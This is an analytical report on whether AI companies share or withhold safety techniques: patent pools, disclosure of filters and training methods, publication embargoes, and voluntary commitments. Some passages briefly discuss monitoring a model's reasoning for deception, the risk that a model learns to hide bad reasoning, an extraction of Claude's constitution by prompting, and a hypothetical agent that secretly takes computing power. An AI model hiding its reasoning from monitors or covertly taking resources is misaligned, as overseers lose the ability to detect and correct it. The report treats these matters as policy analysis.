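Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL) on 8 April 2026. Block and Figma joined as members, and eBay and TD Bank Group sit on the board as observers. In its launch announcement, SAIL says it wants investment to go into AI rather than "legal friction", and warns that firms that make money by suing will acquire some AI patents (Shared AI License Foundation, 2026).

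Each member licenses certain patents to all the others. According to CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), the licence is worldwide and royalty-free, and members cannot transfer or sublicense it. Membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies. According to Scherer's *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (2026), the licence covers foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Claude) and enabling software, including training software. It excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces and versions of a model built for a particular field. The patent attorneys Marks & Clerk call this scope "deliberately narrow".

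The foundation says its members have filed or acquired more than 33,000 patent families since 2019, but most of those probably fall outside the licence. Scherer cites estimates from the data company LexisNexis that about 4.3% of IBM's portfolio would qualify, 3% of Microsoft's, 1.7% of Meta's and 41% of Anthropic's. Anthropic's qualifying patents would make up 0.3% of the shared collection. If Anthropic owns 17 families, about seven would qualify, which implies a shared collection of roughly 2,300 families. This is only a rough estimate because it combines figures from two data providers.

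The launch announcement does not mention safety. Alignment methods are ways of training or checking a model, so the licence should cover most of the ones members have patented. It is less clear whether it covers safeguards. A filter that ships with a model looks like enabling software, but the same filter inside a bank's customer-service chatbot might count as part of a user application and so be excluded. Anthropic's patent on operating a software interface may be excluded too. SAIL could settle this by stating that the licence covers safeguards wherever a member installs them.

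Non-members, including OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, get no rights from SAIL, even for safety. If Microsoft patented a good way to stop agents from deleting their logs, Anthropic could probably use it, while Google would need a separate licence. Linda Biel, managing director of SAIL's management company, told Scherer that it had not ruled out Chinese members but was wary of companies with "a history of not respecting IP rights". That caution is normal in a patent deal but awkward for a safeguard against weapons instructions, which nearly every company needs to adopt.

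SAIL's members have firmer rights than anyone has under OpenAI's pledge, because they have a contract and a buyer of a patent normally has to respect existing licences. The pledge is better for non-members because it requires no fee and no patents in return. A company could offer both by joining SAIL for its patents in general and separately licensing its safety patents to everyone.

SAIL may also grow. It is modeled on the Open Invention Network, whose thousands of members agree not to assert patents against the Linux operating system and related software. But that network charged no fee for most of its history, and Linux was already free to copy. AI companies compete much harder over the technology SAIL covers. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Scherer that several leading firms want to keep their tools proprietary because their businesses are doing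 well.

According to CMS, technical standards could also widen access to patented safeguards. European standards bodies are writing standards to support the European Union's AI Act, and their rules on intellectual property could lead to standard-essential patents, which any company following the standard has to use. If a standard required a patented safeguard, the patent holder's usual promise to license it on fair terms could help companies outside SAIL, and regulators would avoid the problem they had with SawStop.

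### Whether free patents spread a technology

The best evidence on patent sharing comes from green technology. In January 2008 IBM, Nokia, Pitney Bowes and Sony launched the Eco-Patent Commons with the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Companies pledged patents on environmentally useful inventions, and anyone could use them without paying, registering or telling the owner. (This was the scheme that lost track of Hitachi's recycling patent in its catalogue.) The commons eventually covered 248 patents on 94 inventions, and it closed in 2016.

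The economists Bronwyn Hall and Christian Helmers studied 238 of the patents in 2013 and thought the scheme could spread useful technology. After it closed, they and Jorge Contreras compared how often later patents cited the pledged inventions with how often they cited similar unpledged inventions, and surveyed the companies that had taken part. *Green Technology Diffusion* (2018), their paper on this work, found that the scheme had not increased the spread of the pledged inventions.

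Citations are an imperfect measure of how much the pledged patents were used. A factory that uses a free method to clean its waste water has no reason to file a patent, so it would not appear in the data. The scheme also kept no record of users, and its members could not tell whether anyone had benefited. The study therefore shows that the pledges did not noticeably increase follow-on invention, but not how much the patents were used without leading to new ones. The companies also chose which patents to give and had little reason to choose the ones their rivals most wanted.

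The result is still a reason not to expect much from a patent pledge alone in AI, because the pledge would leave out the data and know-how that a safeguard needs. Privacy Filter avoids this problem because a company that downloads it gets a working model. An owner that releases a safeguard this way should also ask users to report whether it works for them.

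## What the leading AI companies publish and what they hold back

The leading AI companies usually publish the idea behind a new safety technique and the results of their own tests. They are slower to release the training data or the finished model, and outsiders don't know how many techniques the companies have never disclosed. Some of what they withhold would be dangerous or illegal to share. But OpenAI has given competitive advantage as one reason for hiding its models' raw reasoning, and scientists at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, have described publication rules meant to protect the company's lead.

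### Five steps of disclosure

A company can disclose up to five things about a safety technique:

1. The idea, meaning what the technique does and roughly how it works.
2. The full recipe, with every step and setting that someone would need to repeat it.
3. The data, meaning the examples that the developer used for training and testing.
4. The code or the model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
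5. The test results, including the failures.

Birch might need a year to rebuild Alder's output filter if Alder published only the idea, but could install it within days if Alder released the weights. Companies don't always take the steps in order. OpenAI, for example, has published detailed test results for an image filter that nobody else could rebuild. All seven releases in the table included at least the idea.

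| Release | Recipe | Data | Code or weights | Test results | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, 2017–2022) | Nearly full | Some | Some code | Yes | Rebuild it with new human judgements |
| Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2022) | Nearly full | Some | No weights | Yes | Rebuild it on another model |
| Deliberative alignment (OpenAI, 2024) | Main steps | No | No | Yes | Build a version with different rules |
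| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, 2025) | Outline | No | Weights | Yes | Run it and modify it |
| Improved Constitutional Classifiers (Anthropic, January 2026) | Detailed | No | No | Yes | Build a similar filter for its own model |
| Claude's constitution (Anthropic, January 2026) | Outline | The text, but not the training examples | No | In separate reports | Train another model on the same text |
| Child-abuse image classifier (OpenAI, November 2026) | Outline | No | No | Yes, in detail | Use it for free, if OpenAI approves |

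### The older alignment methods

Companies that are now competitors developed training from human feedback largely in public. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described it in a joint paper in 2017. OpenAI released code and human comparisons for a text-summarising model in 2020, and Anthropic released more than 160,000 comparisons in 2022. The companies did not release the weights of their commercial models, but a rival that could pay people to compare answers could repeat the method.

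Constitutional AI was even easier to copy. Anthropic's 2022 paper included the principles and the instructions for criticising and rewriting answers, and a rival that follows the method produces its own training data.

In December 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a safety training method for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. OpenAI gives a model its written safety rules and has it reason about how they apply to a request. A second model picks out the good responses, and OpenAI trains on those with the rules removed, so that the model learns to recall the rules by itself. In a final round of training, a judge model with access to the rules scores the answers. OpenAI says the method has made its reasoning models safer in several respects than its earlier models.

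A rival with its own reasoning model could follow these steps using its own rules, but it would have to generate and filter all the examples itself. It would also struggle to check how well the method works in OpenAI's products, because OpenAI hides most of the reasoning that the method is supposed to shape.

### Anthropic's releases of January 2026

Anthropic's first filters against jailbreaks added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. In January 2026 the company published an improved version of *Constitutional Classifiers*. The new filter evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. A first check that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check.

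The lightweight check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity while it writes. The model has already computed that activity, so the probe needs almost no extra computing power. The complete system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic and used about a fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier run on everything. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons. The paper also discloses in a footnote that expert testers had broken an intermediate version, the kind of result a company might prefer to leave out.

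An outsider could rebuild much of this from the paper, which gives the formula for the probe and explains how to average its scores over a run of consecutive words, so that one odd word does not block an innocent answer. The paper leaves out the training examples and the classifiers themselves, which Anthropic built from its own Claude Haiku models and a smaller internal one. It also leaves out the probe weights, but a rival needs the method more, because a probe reads the activity of one particular model and Anthropic's would not work on anyone else's.

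A company that pays to use a lab's model over the internet is worse off, because it usually can't see the internal activity it would need to build a probe. It has to rely on the lab's own filter or use the more expensive kind.

Publishing the paper also made this design prior art, so rivals can't later patent it the way Birch patented its cheaper filter.

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models. The company released it on 21 January 2026 under a CC0 licence, which lets anyone use it for any purpose. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) put its length at over 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

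The text had already leaked. In late 2025 Richard Weiss, apparently without inside access, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of it, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training. It is hard to know how much the leak hastened the release, since Anthropic had already published a shorter constitution in 2023. But the episode suggests that a document is difficult to keep secret once a company has trained a public model on it.

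The constitution describes what Anthropic wants from Claude in much more detail than how the company trains for it. Anthropic says that Claude uses the text to write training material, including conversations, model answers and rankings of possible answers, but it does not say how much of each it uses or in what order. A rival could adopt the whole document and still get a model that behaves quite differently. In January, Anthropic said it aimed to release more materials to help with training and evaluation, but it gave no date.

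The document is still useful without the training method. If Claude refuses a reasonable medical question, a reader can check whether Anthropic intended the refusal or the training went wrong.

### Open filters and testing tools

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, goes further than most of these releases because anyone can download the weights. A user gives the model a written policy and a piece of content, and the model reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. A gaming forum, for example, could ban talk of cheating and later change that rule by editing the policy. OpenAI based the model on an approach it had developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, and trained the model by rewarding it for matching correct human judgements.

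ROOST, which distributes open safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the release, calls it a shared resource that nobody can withdraw. That is true in practice because the Apache licence lets users keep and copy what they have downloaded.

Open weights also let attackers download a filter and try out wordings in private until one gets through. Fortune (2025) reported in November that some safety experts thought OpenAI's open classifiers could give companies a false sense of security. A company that installs an unmodified copy may be less safe than it thinks, though it is probably still safer than a company with no filter.

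Other companies have released similar tools. Meta has published the weights of its Llama Guard filters since 2023, and Google published those of its ShieldGemma filters in 2024. Google has also released the code for SynthID Text, which marks AI-written text with a hidden statistical pattern. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to test other models for bad behaviour, and Anthropic says it has also released some of its automated election tests. OpenAI has released its Privacy Filter.

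These are mostly free-standing filters and tests, so a company can release them without revealing much about how it trains its best model, which may be partly why companies do so. Small developers benefit most. A frontier lab probably already has something as good and would learn more from a detailed paper about the filter that protects a rival's best model.

### A filter to use but not to copy

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents it as part of a wider set of tools for developers and investigators. The classifier looks for uncatalogued images, which older tools miss because they compare uploads with a list of known ones. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), organisations that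 pass OpenAI's vetting can use it for free. They send images to OpenAI and receive scores, but not the model itself.

On the five steps, this is a fairly closed release. OpenAI trained the classifier on restricted case material with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and it could not publish the data because possessing such images is a crime in most countries. Open weights would let offenders practise evading the filter. A vetted organisation does get a working tool on the first day, which is more than most recipes provide, but it depends on OpenAI to keep the service running and free.

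OpenAI was unusually candid about the test results. Its model card for the classifier (OpenAI, 2026) covers training, limitations and performance for different groups. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as much abuse. However, the main signal caught only about 61% of the abusive test images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

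Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether theirs do better. They think a major reason is fear of criticism or even legal liability. The worry is understandable, since OpenAI's rivals can now quote the 61% figure from its card without revealing their own. The card also lets users see where they need more human review.

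### What DeepMind's scientists described

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, mentions a six-month embargo and a rule that researchers must get several approvals. The embargo covered generative AI papers that the company considered strategic.

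Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." Google's rivals had built on that 2017 paper for years, so the company had reason to regret publishing it.

Seven sources is a decent number for a story like this, and their accounts of the motive are consistent. But the rules applied to research in general, and none of the widely reported examples is a safety technique. *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, from Sherwood News, has the closest examples. It says that DeepMind held back work showing its own models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Some of that work may have been safety findings. In the same month, DeepMind published a paper of more than a hundred pages on its approach to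 making very advanced AI safe.

The story is therefore good evidence that DeepMind screened papers for commercial reasons in 2025, but only weak evidence that it hid ways of making models safer. A six-month delay is also different from permanent secrecy, though six months is long in a field where a new generation of models can arrive sooner.

### What staff at OpenAI and Anthropic say

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work went unpublished and that OpenAI should do more to publish it. He wrote under his own name and was otherwise fairly positive about the company, which makes him a credible witness. But he did not say that OpenAI withheld the work to stay ahead of its competitors.

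The other accounts are anonymous and second-hand. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said in 2025 that approval to publish had become harder to get over the previous few years, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. But a former member of the technical staff said the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, had mostly been free to publish. They could both be right, since OpenAI disbanded that team in 2024.

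A senior researcher at Anthropic said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when that hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything. Another said in 2025 that researchers were generally very free to publish and that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the time it would take to write. Both were praising their own employer, and a handful of conversations can't show what happened to any particular project.

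### Why OpenAI hides raw reasoning

OpenAI has made the clearest admission of a commercial motive. When it released its first reasoning models in September 2024, it showed users at most a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring" (quoted in Willison, 2024, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*).

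The monitoring argument for withholding a model's reasoning is serious. A developer can read the reasoning for signs that the model is planning to deceive someone, but only if the model writes it freely. If OpenAI trained the reasoning to look polite and harmless, the model might learn to leave the bad parts out. OpenAI therefore does not train it that way, and does not want to show the unpolished reasoning to the public.

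Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on its models' reasoning. He is probably right, since copying a strong model's reasoning is an easy way to improve a weaker one. Unlike the monitoring argument, this also explains why OpenAI hid the reasoning from businesses that were paying for it and could have agreed not to show it to their own users. OpenAI's open-weight models, released in August 2025, do let people read the raw reasoning, so the company does not think showing it is always too dangerous.

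Monitoring a model's raw reasoning is a promising safety technique. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that it can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and answers. OpenAI has published the idea and ways of testing it, but withholds the raw reasoning that customers would need to use it on OpenAI's main models. A bank that runs an OpenAI agent and wants its own monitor, for example, has to work with less information than OpenAI's monitor gets.

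### Telling the motives apart

The lack of a paper does not show why a company left safety work unpublished. Most such work is probably unfinished or too minor to justify several weeks of writing, though nobody has measured this. The better-documented cases involve other reasons.

| Reason | Best example | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial advantage | OpenAI's hidden reasoning; DeepMind's embargo | OpenAI's own statement; seven anonymous scientists |
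| Lack of time | Anthropic's unpublished research | A few anonymous accounts |
| Security | The weapons rules and examples behind Anthropic's filters | A reasonable inference |
| Legal limits | The images behind OpenAI's classifier | Very strong |
| Fear of criticism | Other companies' child-safety classifiers | The opinion of informed outsiders |

How a company withholds information can help show whether its motive is security or commercial advantage. A fixed delay makes sense for protecting a head start, which loses value as rivals catch up. It makes less sense for instructions that would help an attacker, which are usually just as dangerous six months later. The exception is a delay that gives another company time to fix a flaw. A company worried only about attackers could also share the details in confidence with other labs' safety teams. If it doesn't, it probably has a commercial reason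 or hasn't found the time.

A company often has more than one reason for withholding information. A detailed list of what a weapons filter blocks would help both attackers and competitors, and the company itself may not know which concern led it to keep the list private.

### What the companies promised to share

OpenAI made the earliest of the main promises in its 2018 charter, where it predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research, while "increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". Its record on sharing is mixed. It has given away two useful filters, but it has also cited competition as a reason to hide its models' reasoning, which safety researchers want to read. The charter sets no amount or deadline for sharing, so it is hard to say that OpenAI has broken it.

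In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities, safety concerns and attempts to get around safeguards. This is mostly information about safety findings. The commitment also mentioned shared standards and best practices, but too vaguely to require a company to share any particular technique.

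Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, the same month. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which are again findings rather than safety techniques. If Google learned of a new way to trick chatbots, it could use the agreement to warn Anthropic, but the announcement didn't require Google to explain the filter it built in response. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check who shares what. Anthropic reports that in 2026 the Forum announced plans to share information with organisations that are not members.

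Companies have also been late with simpler disclosures. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, in apparent violation of its promises to governments. A spokesperson said the card was "forthcoming", and Google published one later that month. OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool earlier in the year, and people used it for weeks before the company published a safety report.

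### Scores for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on these promises. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed by 2024. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

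The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

Four of the indicators were about sharing information.

| Indicator | Companies with a point, out of 16 |
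|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |

All 16 got the third point just for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Wang and colleagues did not give them the fourth point for this, because it was unclear whether anyone in the consortium shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with the government, because they had agreed to let the institute test their models directly.

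The lowest-scoring commitment was to protect model weights from theft. The paper gives the average score as both 17% and 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies average 17%. A low score here may partly result from the method, since a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it.

The same problem affects the whole study. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence of what they did, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't publish what it did. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. None of the 30 indicators covers whether a company lets rivals use a safety technique it has developed, so OpenAI could come first while hiding its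 models' reasoning.

Labelling AI-generated images and sound is the closest the companies come to a shared technique. The eight companies whose models produce them averaged 84% on this commitment, higher than the full group's average on any of the other seven commitments. Six of the eight help run a coalition that sets a common technical standard for these labels. A label is of little use if other companies' software can't read it, so each company gains when its competitors adopt the same method.

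The scores are also becoming outdated. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which ranks companies on safety more broadly, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. It gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. None of those three had signed the White House commitments, so the commitments did not cover some of the companies with the most to learn from others.

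### Promises that a regulator can check

European and Californian rules have increased the pressure on companies to disclose. In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models, which they can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, which describes how they will find and manage severe risks. The code lets them remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish, so a regulator may learn about a safeguard that competitors never see.

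California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for violating them. It is not yet clear what counts as a violation, and vague wording in the frameworks makes this harder to determine. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development. They also found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. The prospect of fines gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

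Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other 11 would have scored 54%. Most companies had not adopted these practices, although all were already public. Many were management measures, such as naming an executive responsible for risk, that needed no secret data or special model.

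## Whether a company may withhold a safety technique for commercial advantage

Rivals often ignore safety practices that are already public, but they cannot use a technique that its inventor keeps secret. The argument against keeping one secret for commercial advantage has four premises:

1. The technique would reduce serious harm from rivals' products.
2. Rivals would adopt it.
3. Sharing it would cost the company little compared with the harm it would prevent.
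4. Lost profit does not justify leaving outsiders exposed to that harm.

If all four premises hold for a technique, the company should share it, though it may charge for it and choose how to share it. The premises can hold for some techniques and not others, so a company may be right to withhold one technique but wrong to withhold another.

### Whether sharing would make rivals safer

Secrecy might sometimes make rivals safer. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay about unpublished work at AI labs, raises this possibility without endorsing it. A rival that has to do its own safety research may understand the results better and build them into its products more carefully. It will also have fewer people available to make its models more powerful. The essay adds that embarrassing failures create pressure to improve. When xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, the scandal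 strengthened the case for tighter rules, and it might never have happened if xAI had used another lab's methods.

These benefits depend on the rival doing the work, and it may not. Until it does, its users and other people bear the risk. A rival that receives a technique can still study it. Some scandals over offensive posts may do more good than harm, but that doesn't justify leaving a gap in a filter against weapons instructions.

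In practice, the technique might not help the rival. Some probes only work on the model they were built for, and the rival may already have something just as good. The company usually can't tell, because it can't see inside the rival's systems, but it can describe what the technique does and let the rival decide whether to ask for more.

### Whether rivals would use it

Without regulation, each company can decide for itself whether to use a safety technique. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that cautious labs will adopt new safety methods and slow down, while reckless labs ignore them and speed up. Good safety research with weak regulation could therefore help a reckless lab take the lead.

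This could happen with a method that slows a lab down, such as months of extra testing before each release. It is much less likely with a filter that uses little computing power or with a method that also makes the model more reliable.

The objection also does little to help a company that withholds a technique for profit. A rival that ignores the technique can't win customers with it. If the company fears that sharing the technique would lose it business, it must expect at least one rival to adopt it, which is the second premise. The exception is a technique that a rival could use to make its models more capable without making them safer.

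### What sharing costs

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that governments should publish their alignment methods because doing so gives up almost no strategic advantage. These methods, which help a country keep control of its AI, don't help a rival train a bigger model. The essay compares publishing them to giving up "one second of lead time" to move the doomsday clock back ten minutes.

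This is less convincing for companies, because customers pay for models that behave reliably. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 people, makes the narrower claim that "certain safety advances offer minimal competitive edge". It points out that Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but cooperate on safety information and standards. Its examples from AI are verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, which are not usually why people buy a chatbot.

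A commenter on the closed-door essay argued that a business cares whether its supplier's AI makes everyday mistakes but has little reason to care whether the supplier slightly raises the risk of a global catastrophe, because everyone shares that risk. The essay's author replied that the two problems are hard to separate. For example, an agent that secretly takes computing power for its own tasks costs the customer money and may also be a sign of a much more dangerous model.

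If the commenter is right, a technique that prevents only catastrophes earns its owner little money, so the owner would lose little by sharing it. The third premise would then be strongest for techniques that prevent the worst harms. It is weakest for techniques like agent monitors, which protect both the public and the paying customer.

### Whether lost profit is a good enough reason

A company that keeps a technique secret does not make its rivals' products any worse, and Birch is responsible for the harm its own chatbot does. Companies do not usually have to rescue their competitors' customers. (A duty to share might also leave companies with less reason to invent techniques in the first place.)

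However, failing to help can be wrong too. In the philosopher Peter Singer's well-known example, someone who lets a child drown in a shallow pond to keep their clothes clean does wrong, even though they did not push the child in. Birch may deserve more of the blame than Alder, but that does not protect the person Birch's chatbot harms. Alder's duty to help is strongest if the harm is severe, the victims had no say, and Alder would lose little by helping. It is weak if the technique only prevents minor errors, such as a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours for a restaurant.

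The leading AI companies have also said that they want AI to go well for everyone. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's aim to "ensure AI benefits everyone" and OpenAI's worry about a race that leaves too little time for safety precautions. It recommends joint safety research as one way to avoid such a race. A company that uses statements like these to recruit staff and win public trust has a harder time arguing that its rivals' safety is not its concern.

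Under the fourth premise, a company can still make some profit from a technique. If Alder needs to recover its costs, it can license the secret to Birch under a confidentiality agreement. As with a patent, lost profit can justify a reasonable fee but not a refusal to license.

### Safety hoarding and its motives

*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for labs choosing not to publish important safety research straight away for reasons related to commercial gain. It suggests several motives:

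- A lab can present itself to business customers as the only safe choice.
- Safer models are often more useful, so sharing the technique would improve rivals' products.
- If regulation tightens, a lab with unpublished techniques can comply before its rivals do.
- The lab may get more credit for publishing later, when the public is more worried about AI.
- A technique may be too expensive to use, and publishing it would lead people to ask why the lab doesn't use it.
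- A paper about an unsolved problem can make the lab look bad.

The essay presents these motives with much less confidence than the fact that labs keep some safety work internal, so the list suggests why a lab might withhold a technique but doesn't show how often labs do so.

Hiding an expensive technique is the hardest of these to defend. The lab is not using it, so secrecy protects no product and only hides that a safer option exists. If the technique were published, another lab might find a cheaper version, or a regulator might decide that the safety was worth the price. A lab is less likely to withhold a technique until the public cares more about safety, because another lab could publish the same technique in the meantime, as the essay acknowledges.

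If regulators announce that a rule is coming, labs that want to comply before their competitors gain a reason to hide the techniques that would help everyone meet it. A law that forced labs to publish safety research could also backfire. According to the essay, labs might relabel the research as capability work or do less of it. The confidential audits proposed in the essay seem more promising, because an auditor could see what a lab had withheld without revealing it to attackers or competitors.

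### Why self-driving car companies keep crash data

The best evidence that companies treat safety knowledge as a competitive asset comes from self-driving cars. Records of crashes and near-crashes could help every company improve its software, but companies rarely share more than the law requires. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied why in *My Precious Crash Data*.

The researchers interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations by video during 2023, for 50 to 90 minutes each. All twelve worked with large amounts of driving data. Half were at traditional carmakers or their suppliers, and most of the others worked for specialists in self-driving technology. Two researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

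The interviewees agreed that sharing would be useful. One pointed out that self-driving cars in the San Francisco Bay Area "collect the same data over and over". The interviewees did not see privacy as a major obstacle, since most already blurred faces, and they had ways to handle the large files. Sandhaus and colleagues concluded that such problems could be an excuse for not sharing.

The first real obstacle was that the data gives away how a company works. It can reveal four things:

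- How the company defines danger. One team looked for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist often ends up there after a serious collision.
- How its machine learning works, including sensors and prototypes it has not yet released.
- Where its cars fail, and how it tries to fix them.
- Who might be legally to blame for a crash.

The second obstacle was that interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private property that gave their company a competitive advantage. "The data is the new gold," one said, explaining that the first company to develop a solution is the first to reach the market. Finding the few dangerous moments in large amounts of ordinary driving data is also expensive, and one company had a data-labelling department of 600 to 700 people.

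This is good evidence of how people inside the industry think, but twelve interviews can't show how common the attitude is. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks because companies guard their intellectual property. People who agreed to talk may have been unusually open. The study also covers only a Western view of the industry. Its participants worked with data, and senior executives may have had other reasons for keeping that data secret.

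The data also mixes safety findings, such as the bare record of a crash, with parts of safety techniques, such as the labels and search tools. Sandhaus and colleagues recommend separating the two as far as possible. For example, companies could contribute dangerous road situations to a shared simulator without revealing the software that handles them. University researchers could also act as go-betweens, and several participants said they would be more willing to share with them than with competitors.

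One participant's company was working on federated learning, in which a shared model learns from each company's data without the data leaving that company. AI labs could try a similar approach to train a jailbreak filter, although the finished filter might still reveal something about the examples it was trained on.

*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that hoarding appeared earlier in self-driving cars because buyers already demanded safety and companies had to demonstrate it before they could put cars on the road. If so, hoarding in AI could get worse as customers and regulators start to care more about safety.

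### Methods that also make models more capable

A company can have reasons other than commercial advantage for withholding a technique. One way to test its reason is to ask whether it would still keep the technique secret if it had nothing to sell.

A dual-use method might pass this test, because it could help every lab build more dangerous models. The main disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano, who helped develop it at OpenAI, defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study its failures, and that more ambitious alignment methods used many of the same parts. He also thought that other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and that less elegant methods could do much of the same job. His "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI from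 2017 to 2020, which included early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

A critic replied in the comments that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano thought the easy-to-use chat format mattered more, and that people would soon have noticed how good the models were. Once the critic explained that the $10 billion was out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, Christiano said he would probably agree. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

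Both estimates are based on little data, and they concern the effect of ChatGPT rather than the effect of publishing the method. The critic was probably right that human feedback mattered commercially. He pointed to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically and which some people guessed had been trained without human feedback.

Christiano's point that others would have invented the method anyway limits both the capability and the safety that rivals gain from publication. If rivals would find a method within six months, publishing it today gives them only six months of extra capability and six months of extra safety. The decision still depends on which effect is larger.

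*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a reason to think that sharing capability research could slow a race. In its mathematical model, labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake. If all research is open, each lab's discoveries also advance every other lab, so each lab bears all of the danger its research adds. The labs then slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But the paper notes that in practice labs release research late and keep some of it private, and that published findings reach foreign rivals. A single lab publishing one dual-use method is also very different from all labs sharing all their research, as the model assumes.

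A lab may be able to publish the safety part of its work and withhold the details that add capability. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* recommends this, even if it makes the work harder to reproduce. Separating the two is easiest for monitors, evaluations and tools for inspecting a model. It is harder for scalable oversight, which helps people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check, because better supervision can also be used to train a more capable model.

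A lab that withholds a safety technique because of its dual-use danger should also be cautious about using it. If the lab says faster progress would be dangerous, then uses the technique to speed up work on its own next model, its explanation is hard to believe.

### Attackers and wasted effort

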